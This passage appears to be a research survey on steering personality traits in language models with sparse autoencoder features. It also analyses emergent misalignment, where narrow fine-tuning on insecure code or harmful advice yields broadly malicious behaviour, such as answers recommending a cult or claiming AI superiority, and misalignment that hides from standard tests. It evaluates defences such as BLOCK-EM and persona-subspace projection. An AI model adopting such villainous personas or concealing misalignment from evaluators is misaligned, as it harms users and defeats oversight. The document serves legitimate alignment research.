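A character also has milder traits, which psychologists most often measure with the Big Five: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Two studies from 2026 steered these traits in the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for a single latent for each trait. For each trait, they generated 500 pairs of sentences describing opposite reactions to the same situation, and kept the latents that were active much more often in one side of the pairs than in the other. They then steered the model with each of these latents, gave it a personality questionnaire, and measured the share of answers that showed the trait.

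Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, steered with many latents at once, turning some up and others down. Judges read pairs of journal entries, one steered and one not, and picked the one that showed more of the trait. Courtis and Hu counted a change as detected if the judges were right on more than 80% of a set of 20 pairs. Judges would almost never reach that threshold by guessing, so even a 50% detection rate is far above chance.

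| Trait | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up | Detected by AI judges | Detected by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 78% | 58% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 94% | 98% |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 74% | 65% |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 92% | 95% |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |

The three questionnaire scores are from Zhang and colleagues, and the detection rates are from Courtis and Hu. Steering clearly works for neuroticism but hardly at all for openness. Conscientiousness was easy to detect in the journals, but its questionnaire score changed little, perhaps because the unsteered model already scored 0.87.

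Courtis and Hu's best settings used 13 latents for extraversion and 39 for conscientiousness. Openness used 25 on the positive side alone, the most their initial search allowed. This counts against the idea that an SAE gives each trait its own latent, although a search that favors strong effects may add latents that aren't strictly needed. At moderate steering strength, the journal steered toward neuroticism described worries about paying bills, but at the highest strength it became incoherent fragments about "the assistant".

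A latent that detects a trait may also do nothing to produce it. Zhang and colleagues found one that was active on 88% of conscientious reactions and 10% of careless ones, but steering with it barely changed the model's answers. The conscientiousness latent they did use is active mostly on full stops, so its role would be hard to guess from its top tokens. Psychologists who reviewed 723 candidates accepted 138, or 19%, which is close to the success rate for misalignment latents. An AI judge accepted 286, and the psychologists rejected nearly two-thirds of those. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that trait directions found without an SAE also detected personality well but steered it unreliably.

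### Side effects of changing a trait

Neither study reports how steering one trait affected the other four. Courtis and Hu expect some of them to change, but leave measuring this to future work. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding that supports their expectation. Bhandari and colleagues found that steering directions for the Big Five aren't geometrically independent.

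Zhang and colleagues measured how steering affected social skills. Steering towards extraversion raised scores for expressing oneself from 0.45 to 0.52, but lowered ethical competence from 0.46 to 0.36 and impulse control from 0.56 to 0.44. Steering towards neuroticism raised creativity and lowered trust. They argue that these trade-offs match those in human psychology and therefore show that the latents capture whole traits.

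Some of the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Agreeableness reportedly improves anger management, but increasing it left the score at 0.515, and only decreasing it changed the score. Artistic skill rose from 0.62 to 0.77 with extraversion, which is what two more correct answers out of 13 would produce. Even if the match with human psychology holds, making an assistant livelier would still worsen its ethical judgement.

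Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing*, come closest to testing all five traits together. They divided each trait into six facets and learned a vector for each facet from a combination of SAE latents. Before each reply, the model selected the facets that were relevant to the question. They tested whether the model could play 26 fictional characters with all five traits right.

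On questions set in everyday situations, Qwen3-4B managed this for 2 characters without help, 8 with a written description of the traits, 20 with the vectors and 23 with both. So the vectors can adjust several traits at once without losing the others. But the team tuned them for this purpose, so the result is weak evidence about single latents. Vectors made without an SAE, by subtracting average activations for opposite traits, also worked for 20 characters. In Mistral-7B, though, they caused dialogue errors such as repetition in 26% of cases, compared with 3% for the SAE vectors. When Zhang and colleagues used this subtraction method to steer towards neuroticism, only 14% of answers were usable.

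Researchers may be able to predict which latents will have the messiest effects and avoid them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured how consistent the effect was across passages and how many unrelated latents it disturbed. Statistics available before steering, such as how crowded a latent's direction is, partly predicted both. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing latents this way reduced the disturbance but didn't make the effects more consistent, and the most useful statistic differed from model to model. Duan steered at one token of short Wikipedia passages, so it is unknown whether this method would work for a persona that has to last through a conversation.

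## Whether overlap between features spreads misalignment

Steering along one feature direction also changes the measured strength of any feature whose direction overlaps with it. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that fine-tuning has the same effect unintentionally. On their account, training on insecure code strengthens the model's features for insecure code and also strengthens features for toxic language, because their directions are nearby. If they are right, emergent misalignment is a side effect of superposition, and a model could start to act like a villain without having a feature that represents a villain.

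### From overlap to spillover

Suppose training lowers the loss on insecure code by raising the value of one feature, with direction d_insecure, by an amount α. In the standard picture, the activation h then changes by

Δh ≈ α d_insecure

The reading of another feature j, with direction d_j, therefore changes by

Δf_j ≈ α ⟨d_j, d_insecure⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. This is the arithmetic of steering, except that training picks the direction.

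In Gemma-2 2B, the average similarity to toxic features was 0.209 for insecure-code features and 0.047 for secure-code features, so the predicted spillover into toxicity is about 4.4 times as large for insecure code. For example, if training raises the code feature by 10, the predicted toxicity reading rises by about 2.1 after insecure code and 0.5 after secure code.

The formula assumes that the model reads each feature along the same direction it writes it. In an SAE, this would mean tying the encoder and decoder weights, which trained SAEs often don't do. As with French and dog, if the model read toxicity along a direction at right angles to insecure code, there would be no spillover, even though the two features would overlap as much as before. A threshold or a negative bias would also block a small false reading. So overlap makes spillover possible, but the amount of spillover depends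 on how later layers read the features.

### How close insecure code is to toxicity

Minegishi and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B), Llama-3.1 8B, and gpt-oss 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used the narrowest public SAEs available. To find latents for insecure code, they gave the model a code sample followed by a request to classify it as insecure or secure, and recorded the activations at the last token. They kept the 100 latents that correlated most strongly with the insecure label, and chose latents for secure code in the same way. To find latents for toxicity, they compared texts with very high and very low toxicity scores.

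In all five models, the insecure-code latents were closer to the toxic latents than the secure-code latents were. In Gemma-2 2B, latents for wrong health, career and legal advice were also closer to the toxic latents than those for correct advice were. The pattern held in almost every layer examined. During fine-tuning, Gemma-2 2B's activations on the test questions quickly moved towards the insecure-code latents, while their similarity to the secure-code latents stayed flat or fell. Misaligned outputs increased over the same period.

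The pattern is consistent enough to suggest a real link between the two groups of latents, but the similarity scores are hard to interpret. For each score, the researchers found every code latent's closest match in the toxic group and averaged the similarities of these matches. Two random directions in Gemma-2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but the best of 100 random matches is about 0.05. The score of 0.047 for secure code is therefore roughly what chance would produce, and the ratio of 4.4 mostly compares a real similarity with noise.

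The derivation also calls for a different measure, because if training strengthens many code latents at once, the effect on a toxic latent depends on its overlap with all of them, not only with the closest one. In the extreme case, each code latent has an overlap of 0.209 with one toxic latent, and its overlaps with the other 99 average zero. The average overlap is then only 0.002, and most toxic latents would hardly change.

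When a prompt asks the model to classify code, a latent that correlates with the label "insecure" at the end of the prompt might represent insecure code or the verdict that something is bad. A verdict latent would plausibly lie close to toxicity, but training on code without a classification request might not strengthen it. Unless the researchers first remove latents that appear in both groups, each of these also counts as a perfect match with itself. About 17 shared latents out of 100 would produce a score near 0.209 if all the others were at chance.

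The toxic latents may also not represent misalignment well. In most layers of Gemma-2 2B, the tokens they favour are mainly swear words. By contrast, one misaligned answer recommends starting a cult, and another claims that AIs are superior to humans because they have no emotional bias. A feature for swearing could lie near a feature for malice, but the similarity scores don't measure whether it does.

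Minegishi and colleagues conclude that models whose insecure-code and toxic features are more similar are more prone to emergent misalignment, but Llama-3.1 8B doesn't fit this pattern. It has the highest similarity, 0.303, but gave fewer misaligned outputs than Gemma-2 2B. The two models' SAEs differ in width and design, so their scores may not be comparable, and fine-tuning can change some models more easily than others. Even so, with only five models, one clear exception leaves little support for a trend between models. The comparison between insecure and secure code within each model is stronger evidence.

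### Removing the data nearest to toxic features

If closeness to toxic features causes misalignment, removing the training samples closest to those features should reduce it. Minegishi and colleagues tried this with a mixture of secure and insecure code. They compared each sample's activation with the directions of the toxic features, dropped the closest half, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. The table compares this filter with others. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

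| Training data | Misaligned outputs | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Filtered by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

Filtering data by its similarity to toxic features cut misaligned outputs by 34.5%, compared with 3.4% for random removal. The effect was larger in Gemma-2 9B, where filtering reduced the number of misaligned outputs from 62 to 27 and random removal reduced it to 53. These results suggest that similarity to toxic features is useful for choosing which data to remove.

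The comparison with the judge is much closer than the paper's wording suggests. In the abstract, Minegishi and colleagues report "stronger mitigation" than the judge achieved, and in the main text they take the gap as a sign that their filter targets the responsible features better. But the gap is only two outputs (34.5% against 32.2%), which is too small to support either conclusion. The judge also had odd instructions, which were to look for violence, hate, sexual content and criminal planning, and to ignore code that was merely buggy. One of the insecure samples gives every user full access to a log file, which hardly fits any of those categories. A judge told to look for insecure code might well do better.

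The perplexity figures are more favourable to the hypothesis. After filtering, the model predicted insecure code about as well as it did after random removal. If the filter had reduced misalignment only by removing most of the insecure code, the model should have predicted such code worse. The filter may therefore have found samples that matter more than others, though the difference in perplexity is tiny and secure code also helps a model predict insecure code.

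None of this shows that the harm spreads through overlap. A sample's activation can lie close to a toxic direction because the model represents that sample as malicious, and removing malicious samples should reduce misalignment under almost any explanation of how it emerges. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. They say the next step is to change the distance between features directly and see whether misalignment changes as a result.

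### Training changes weights, not activations

The derivation treats the change in an activation as if it were the training update. But training changes the weights, and the activations on a new question change only as a result. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that Minegishi and colleagues never measured a gradient, and that they assume the original and fine-tuned models share one dictionary of features. Sharing a dictionary seems a reasonable assumption, because SAEs usually still work after further training, so leaving out the weight update matters more.

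A single layer is enough to show why. Let the layer turn an input x into an activation h = Wx, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. A plain training step with step size η changes the weights by

ΔW = −η g xᵀ

On a different input x′, the activation then changes by

Δh′ = ΔW x′ = −η (x · x′) g

The direction of the change is the same for every input, but its size depends on how similar the new input is to the training input. If g points opposite to d_insecure, and α is the change on the training input itself, the spillover on the new input is

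Δf_j ≈ α (x · x′ / x · x) ⟨d_j, d_insecure⟩

Spillover requires similarity both between the features and between the prompts. With α = 10 and a feature overlap of 0.209, the toxicity reading rises by 1.05 if the ratio of dot products is 0.5, but only by 0.21 if it is 0.1. Real fine-tuning takes many steps across many layers, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Two other studies suggest that similarity between prompts does matter. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the activations on training prompts and test questions in similar directions, and that the shifts were more alike when the activations had overlapped more before training. When they replaced the training prompts' main directions with random ones, the relationship almost disappeared. Li and colleagues found more evil answers to questions closer to the training data. They also found that bad advice rewritten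 as code caused only about half as much misalignment on average as the original. Both results fit the idea that a training change spreads to similar prompts, but they don't show that it spreads from one feature to its neighbours.

### Packing or related meaning

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features must overlap, but only slightly. By the Welch bound, a dictionary of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions can at best keep every overlap down to about 0.02, so crowding alone gives no reason to expect overlaps of 0.2. In toy networks, features that often occur together have similar directions, which seems a better explanation for overlaps that large.

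Minegishi and colleagues also favour it. They suggest that insecure code and toxic language occur together in pre-training text, perhaps on online coding forums. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, many of the pages that most activated misalignment latents contained stories about villains and domination, which suggests a different source. But that study trained its models on bad advice rather than insecure code, so coding forums could still be the source for models trained on insecure code.

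Part of the similarity could also come from the SAEs. Narrow SAEs tend to blend correlated features into one latent, so two latents may have similar directions because each contains some of the other's feature. Repeating the measurement with wider SAEs would show how much of the 0.209 remains.

If the overlap reflects related meaning, "interference" is a slightly misleading word for it. People who plant security holes in other people's programs are more likely than most to be malicious, so a model whose malice feature becomes more active when it detects such a hole is using a real pattern in its training text. The overlap would then carry useful information about the person who wrote the code, which is close to the rival account.

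### The rival account: who would write this?

According to Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. They compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

We can write this as an ordinary probability calculation. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being a villain. A villain would plant an unrequested security hole in half of all programs, and a good assistant would do so by mistake in 1%. After one insecure program, the probability of a villain is

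(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

A second such program raises the probability to 0.96. If the user had asked for the security hole, both characters would be equally likely to supply it, and the probability would stay at 0.01.

Gradient descent can produce this effect without the model reasoning about characters explicitly. Suppose the model's predictions are a weighted mixture of what each character would write, with weights that come from a softmax (a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities). The gradient then changes each character's score in proportion to its probability after seeing the answer minus its probability before. In the example, this difference is 0.34 − 0.01 = 0.33 for the villain, so the villain's score rises. Both accounts therefore work through gradients, but they differ over whether harm spreads because two directions happen to be close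 or because one kind of character explains both behaviours.

Marks and colleagues support their account with cases that don't involve harm. In one, a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. The model playing a character from that period would explain both answers. But archaic bird names and outdated facts also occur together in old books, so their features may have similar directions, and the overlap account can explain this case too.

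Subliminal learning is harder for the inference account to explain. In an experiment that Minegishi and colleagues cite, a model told to like owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also showed a preference for owls. A reader could not tell from the numbers that the first model had this preference. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the features for these numbers lie near features for owls, but this is a guess.

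### Observations that would separate them

Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code became misaligned, but models trained on the same code presented as educational did not become similarly misaligned. If overlap between the features for insecure code and toxicity fully explained the result, the reason for writing the code shouldn't matter. The finding is the best evidence for the inference account.

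Evidence from educational prompts isn't decisive, because these prompts also activate different features and so change the gradient. Nadaf did not find the expected difference in Qwen2.5-14B's behaviour. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The first training step, however, showed a small difference in the expected direction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide the problem, which returns when a test question contains cues from the training data. A low rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions may therefore understate the misalignment a model learned from reframed data.

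Repeating the similarity measurement with the educational data would help. If the latents for that data are as close to toxicity as those for ordinary insecure code, overlap can't explain a difference in behaviour.

Misalignment can also appear without training, when gradient spillover can't happen because the weights don't change. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of harmful advice into the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro and then asked it unrelated questions. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents to consult. It was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as example questions and responses, with a blank response left for the model to fill in. When the prompt presented the advice as documents but also asked the model to continue in their style, the rate for financial advice rose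 to 68%.

The harmful content was the same each time, so an overlap between its features and toxic ones can't explain the gap by itself. The rate depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. This only partly fits the inference account. A log of the assistant's own harmful answers should be strong evidence about its character, but with no request to continue, it produced a rate of just 3.9%. A request to continue a style is also an instruction, which the model may simply have followed. The result may not apply widely, since several other leading models showed no gap.

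If fine-tuning makes a model adopt an evil persona, the model should give evil answers on most subjects. If misalignment instead spreads through overlapping features, evil answers should become rarer as questions become less like the training data. Li and colleagues compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models prompted to act evil. Distance from the training data had an average correlation of −0.75 with evil answers in the fine-tuned models and −0.08 in the prompted models.

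However, models differed widely around this average. With the evil prompt, the correlation was −0.66 in Olmo 3.1 32B, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma 3 27B. So the behavior of at least one prompted villain did depend on the subject. Li and colleagues also found that adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how evil the answers were. A random token provides almost no evidence about who is speaking, so this result counts somewhat against a purely inferential account.

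If every kind of bad data strengthens the same villainous persona, the misalignment directions should be similar. Li and colleagues found that in Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. These results suggest that different data can produce misalignment in different ways. Training may spill over into different neighbouring features, or the model may infer different kinds of bad character, such as a careless adviser and a saboteur.

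The inference account predicts more misalignment when the same amount of bad data covers more subjects, because someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code is more likely to be malicious than someone who is wrong about only one of them. The simple spillover account predicts roughly the sum of the subjects' separate effects.

Nadaf trained one model on all four subjects and compared it with a model that combined the weight changes from four separate training runs. The log-probability of a set of misaligned answers rose by 128 with joint training and by 116 with the combined changes. The inference account predicts a difference in this direction, but training on a harmless mixture also raised the log-probability by 115. The judged answers were also inconclusive. The four-subject model was misaligned 27% of the time, against an average of 15% for single subjects, but this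 difference could easily be chance. A mixture of only code and finance reached 41%.

All these tests vary the training data or the prompt, so they change meaning and geometry together. A more direct test would compare features that are close to insecure code in direction but unrelated in meaning with features that are related in meaning but nearly at right angles to it. During fine-tuning on insecure code, spillover should strengthen the nearby but unrelated features, such as one for gardening. Inference about the speaker should instead strengthen features related in meaning, such as a wish to deceive, whatever their direction.

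## Blocking persona directions during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning makes a model malicious by strengthening persona features, keeping those features from strengthening during training should let the model learn a narrow task without changing its character. Developers can also filter the training data, as Minegishi and colleagues did, but a company that lets customers fine-tune its models may not want to discard their data. Several researchers have therefore tried to constrain the model's activations.

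### Choosing latents that work in both directions

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a public SAE with about 131,000 latents for layer 20 of 32. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. Then they looked for latents that control the difference between the two models. Their search follows OpenAI's procedure for GPT-4o, with the same 44 test questions and the same limit on incoherent answers, but it starts from the 250 latents that fell most as well as the 250 that rose most. They then applied an induce-and-repair test, keeping a latent only if pushing the original model the way the latent had moved induced misalignment and pushing the misaligned model the opposite way repaired it. Of these, they chose the 20 that repaired misalignment best.

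The steering tests mattered for choosing which latents to constrain. Constraining 20 random latents didn't reduce misalignment, and constraining the 20 whose activations had changed most reduced it only partly.

### The one-sided penalty

During the protected fine-tuning run, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same training text. For each chosen latent, let z be its value in the model being trained and z⁰ its value in the frozen copy. K⁺ is the set of chosen latents that rose in the misaligned model, and K⁻ is the set that fell. For each token of a training answer, the penalty is

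L_block = Σ_K⁺ ReLU(z − z⁰)² + Σ_K⁻ ReLU(z⁰ − z)²

Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the average of this penalty, where λ sets how strict the constraint is.

Suppose a villain latent in K⁺ has a value of 0.5 in the frozen copy. If its value in the trained model is 0.4, the ReLU turns −0.1 into 0, so the penalty is zero, as it is for any value up to 0.5. If the value rises to 0.7, the penalty is 0.04. The slope of the penalty, 2(z − z⁰), is zero at 0.5 and grows from there, so the penalty resists large increases much more strongly than tiny ones. Latents outside the chosen set have no penalty.

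The direction of movement matters. The method worked much less well when Ustaomeroglu and Qu randomly swapped latents between K⁺ and K⁻, and less well when they constrained only one of the two sets. This fits the GPT-4o results, in which fine-tuning on bad advice both strengthened malicious personas and weakened the assistant persona.

### Results in six domains

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to a separate set of test prompts were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ at 1,000. With λ at 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. When the researchers also froze every layer above layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, while incoherence stayed close to its original level.

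They then reused the 20 latents from the finance model while fine-tuning on six domains of harmful data. With λ at 13,000, misalignment was 93% lower on average than with ordinary fine-tuning. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and in-domain performance fell by 4.14% in relative terms. In-domain performance means giving the *bad* answers that the training data taught, so the small fall shows that the model still learned to give them in the training domain, while its answers to other questions stayed mostly harmless.

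The 93% figure may be somewhat too high, because there were only 29 test prompts and the researchers report one strength from a range they tried on those prompts. But the method also worked in two other models with their own SAEs, so the general result looks solid. All the lessons were harmful, so these tests don't show how much the penalty would interfere with an ordinary lesson.

Misalignment fell as the researchers constrained more latents, with a sharp drop between 10 and 13 latents. The three latents added at that point had little effect when constrained alone. The effect seems to depend on constraining enough latents together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one latent holds the whole persona.

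### Other defences during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives. A KL penalty discourages any change in the model's output probabilities, and inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. The other two steer the model, either during training or afterwards. BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of them at a similar level of in-domain performance.

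Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) independently tested the side effects of such alternatives in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful code and on three kinds of harmful advice. Averaged over the four datasets, the KL penalty cut misalignment from 18.8% to 1.6%, but it nearly halved the rate of bad answers within the trained domain, from 35.7% to 19.2%. Its effect on a harmless task was more worrying. The model had to learn arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the swapped versions, while the KL penalty kept it at 0–1%. Inoculation prompting preserved the narrow behavior the model was trained on but only reduced misalignment to 11.5%.

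Kaczér and colleagues' best method mixes in 5% extra examples of ordinary helpful answers, without intervening on the model's features. The examples are chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than the original model does. This reduced misalignment by an average of 94.3%, and the model still learned the narrow task. Neither they nor Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared this method with BLOCK-EM, so it is unclear which works better. But because the results are similar, a developer who only wants to prevent misalignment may not need an SAE.

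### Misalignment returns with longer training

The BLOCK-EM results above come from training runs with one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties. After two passes through the financial data with λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so training had not pushed the chosen latents up on the training answers.

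The researchers considered three explanations for the misalignment that appeared despite the penalty. The latents might have changed their meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer constrained the features it was meant to. The layers above layer 20 might have learned to produce misaligned answers from activations that looked harmless. Or training might have led the model to use other directions within layer 20 that have the same effect as the chosen latents.

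The researchers' evidence is weakest against the explanation that a latent changed meaning. The SAE still reconstructed layer 20 well, but it could do so even if one latent had come to respond to something different. The evidence against the explanation that later layers brought the misalignment back is better, because misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen. In another test, the researchers replaced the layer-20 activation for each generated token with the one from the original model. Misalignment fell to 0%, although the later layers were unchanged, so the information that makes the answers misaligned must pass through layer 20.

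They repeated their search on the model that had become misaligned again, to look for other directions. The new latents could still steer the model, though less strongly than the original 20. The misalignment a latent induces plus the misalignment it repairs averaged 14 percentage points for the new latents and 24 for the original ones. Constraining 100 latents drawn from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout the longer runs.

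### A persona subspace without an SAE

Nadaf's approach in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* needs neither an SAE nor a misaligned model. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first generates an answer under a neutral instruction. It then processes the answer twice, once after an instruction describing a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after an instruction describing a careful and helpful writer. Because the answer is identical both times, the difference between the two sets of activations reflects the description of the writer.

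Nadaf averaged these differences over the tokens of each answer, for 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code). Nadaf then used singular value decomposition to find the four directions that best summarise the differences for each subject. Each subject's four directions span a four-dimensional subspace.

The four subjects' persona subspaces have an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, while random subspaces would score 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal versus casual, overlap even more across subjects, at 0.80. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lies outside the shared style subspace, so the persona directions represent more than style.

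To block the persona, Nadaf used a version of the subspace with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace at one layer, the projection is

h ← h − QQᵀh

The block sets the activation's component along each chosen persona direction to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Nadaf applied it at every token during fine-tuning and switched it off before testing.

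After ordinary fine-tuning on risky financial advice, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. When the persona subspace was projected out during training, none of 2,100 answers were. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%, so removing four random directions isn't enough. But the random subspace is an imperfect control because it typically holds less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace holds much more. A fairer control would remove an unrelated subspace that holds a similar share of the squared length to the persona subspace.

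The persona subspace also overlaps with the direction for the model's assistant character, so the projection might have worked by disrupting that character. Nadaf repeated the experiment after removing the overlap, and the misalignment rate was still 0%.

The projection had a much smaller effect when Nadaf applied it only after fine-tuning, while the misaligned model was answering. The misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. The subspace seems to matter much more for forming the misalignment than for expressing it, although the projection may just be less effective after fine-tuning.

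### The cost to the narrow lesson

The projection also stopped the model from learning the behaviour in the training data. The share of financial answers showing the trained recklessness fell from 90% to 0%. Nadaf had decided in advance to accept a loss of at most five percentage points, so the method failed badly by that standard.

This result is less informative than it looks, because the same alignment score measures both outcomes. If the projection makes every answer more responsible, both rates must fall. Giving reckless financial advice may also be part of the persona that the method removes. Nadaf can't tell whether the projection removes only a harmful character or the ability to take on any character. Asking the protected model to play a villain in a story, and then a harmless character, would help separate these possibilities.

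### Why blocking the weight updates failed

Nadaf also removed the same subspace from the gradients of the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that training could not change what those matrices write along the persona directions. The misalignment rate barely changed (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without this step), and the model still learned to give reckless advice.

This can happen because training changes a matrix's input as well as its weights. A matrix W with input x writes Wx to the residual stream, and the part along the persona directions is QᵀWx. The filter makes QᵀΔW = 0, so the update ΔW adds nothing to this part. But training also changes earlier layers, which changes x, and the original W can then write more along the persona directions. The activation projection would remove that contribution wherever it came from. This may not be the full explanation, and the two experiments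 also trained different sets of matrices.

### The first training step

Nadaf also asked whether training pushes a model towards misalignment from the very start. For a set of questions unrelated to code, let M be the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of a harmless one. The first step of the Adam optimiser changes every weight by about the same amount, in the direction u = −sign(∇L), where L is the loss on the training data. The dot product

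R = ∇M · u

then estimates how the first step changes M. A positive R means that the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

In 69% of 75 groups of questions, R was larger for insecure code than for the same code presented as educational. This fits the inference account, although the difference was only about 7% of the average value. After Nadaf adjusted for scale, a training step on harmless chat moved the model towards the misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did, so most of the effect is unrelated to bad intent.

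The first step also predicted which questions would change most over the rest of training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. However, the first step on one dataset predicted the changes from the other dataset nearly as well, which suggests that some questions are just easier to shift. The calculation doesn't use the persona subspace, so it can't show that the first step acts through that subspace.

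### What each method removes and spares

Casademunt and colleagues introduced an earlier method of the same kind, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. It projects chosen directions out of the activations during training and then tests the model without the projection. The directions come from an SAE or from principal component analysis. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the version using principal component analysis cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a Mistral model. Unlike Nadaf's method, it needs a misaligned model to find the directions. BLOCK-EM needs one too, but its latents can be reused in other domains.

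Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version, removing a single persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random direction, and they conclude that it kept the narrow skill. But the rate after ordinary fine-tuning was about 28%, on what appears to be the same measure, so removing any direction may have greatly weakened the skill.

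| Constraint during training | Broad misalignment | Trained narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on 20 latents (BLOCK-EM) | 93% lower | 4% lower |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 27.7% → 0.0% | 90% → 0% |
| Persona subspace removed from weight gradients | 26.7% → 26.6% | 80% → 82% |
| One persona direction removed, compared with a random one | 5.1% → 2.0% | 10.4% → 8.0% |

The studies used different models, data and graders, so comparing the rows can't show which method is better. BLOCK-EM has the best evidence that the model still learns the narrow task, perhaps because the method leaves each latent at its original level instead of removing it.

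Subtracting a persona direction from a model's activations during fine-tuning can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 24% to 50% in the 7B version, averaged over three runs each. Suppose fitting the training data requires a value of 2 along the persona direction, and the researchers subtract 3 each time. The weights can learn to produce 5 to compensate, and the value is 5 once the subtraction stops. Preventative steering uses the same effect in reverse by adding the direction during training. A projection sets the value to zero whatever the weights produce, so producing a larger value doesn't lower the training loss.

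Drake and Eberstadt suggest that removing a persona direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. But Nadaf's projection worked on risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, which are also openly harmful. The difference between subtracting and projecting therefore seems to explain the backfiring better than the type of data does, though the two studies also trained their models differently.

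### Were the chosen latents an incomplete description?

Misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM, so the 20 latents weren't the only route to it. They may have described only part of the persona, and the newly found latents support this. An SAE can divide one feature among many latents, and the researchers chose the number 20.

However, the new latents may belong to a different persona. If one harmful persona is blocked, training could strengthen another that gives the same financial advice, such as a careless adviser instead of a cruel one. Researchers could check this by comparing the model's original harmful answers with those it gives after misalignment returns. If the model first seeks power and later only gives reckless tips, the new latents probably don't represent the rest of the original persona.

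The penalty could also have missed changes in the original persona. It applies only to training answers, so the 20 latents' activations might stay the same on financial questions but rise on the test questions. The penalty depends on the SAE's encoder, and absorption can keep a latent inactive when its feature is present, so the activation could move along that latent's decoder direction without penalty.

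Nadaf's projection doesn't have this second weakness, and it did better over two passes through the data, with a misalignment rate of 0.02% compared with 25% for ordinary fine-tuning. But that model never learned to give reckless advice, the narrow behavior from which misalignment could have spread. A closer comparison would project the 20 BLOCK-EM decoder directions out of layer 20 during an equally long run. If misalignment still returned, the set of directions would be incomplete, and if it didn't, the penalty would more likely be at fault.

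## Sparse-autoencoder features compared with other ways to read and steer a persona

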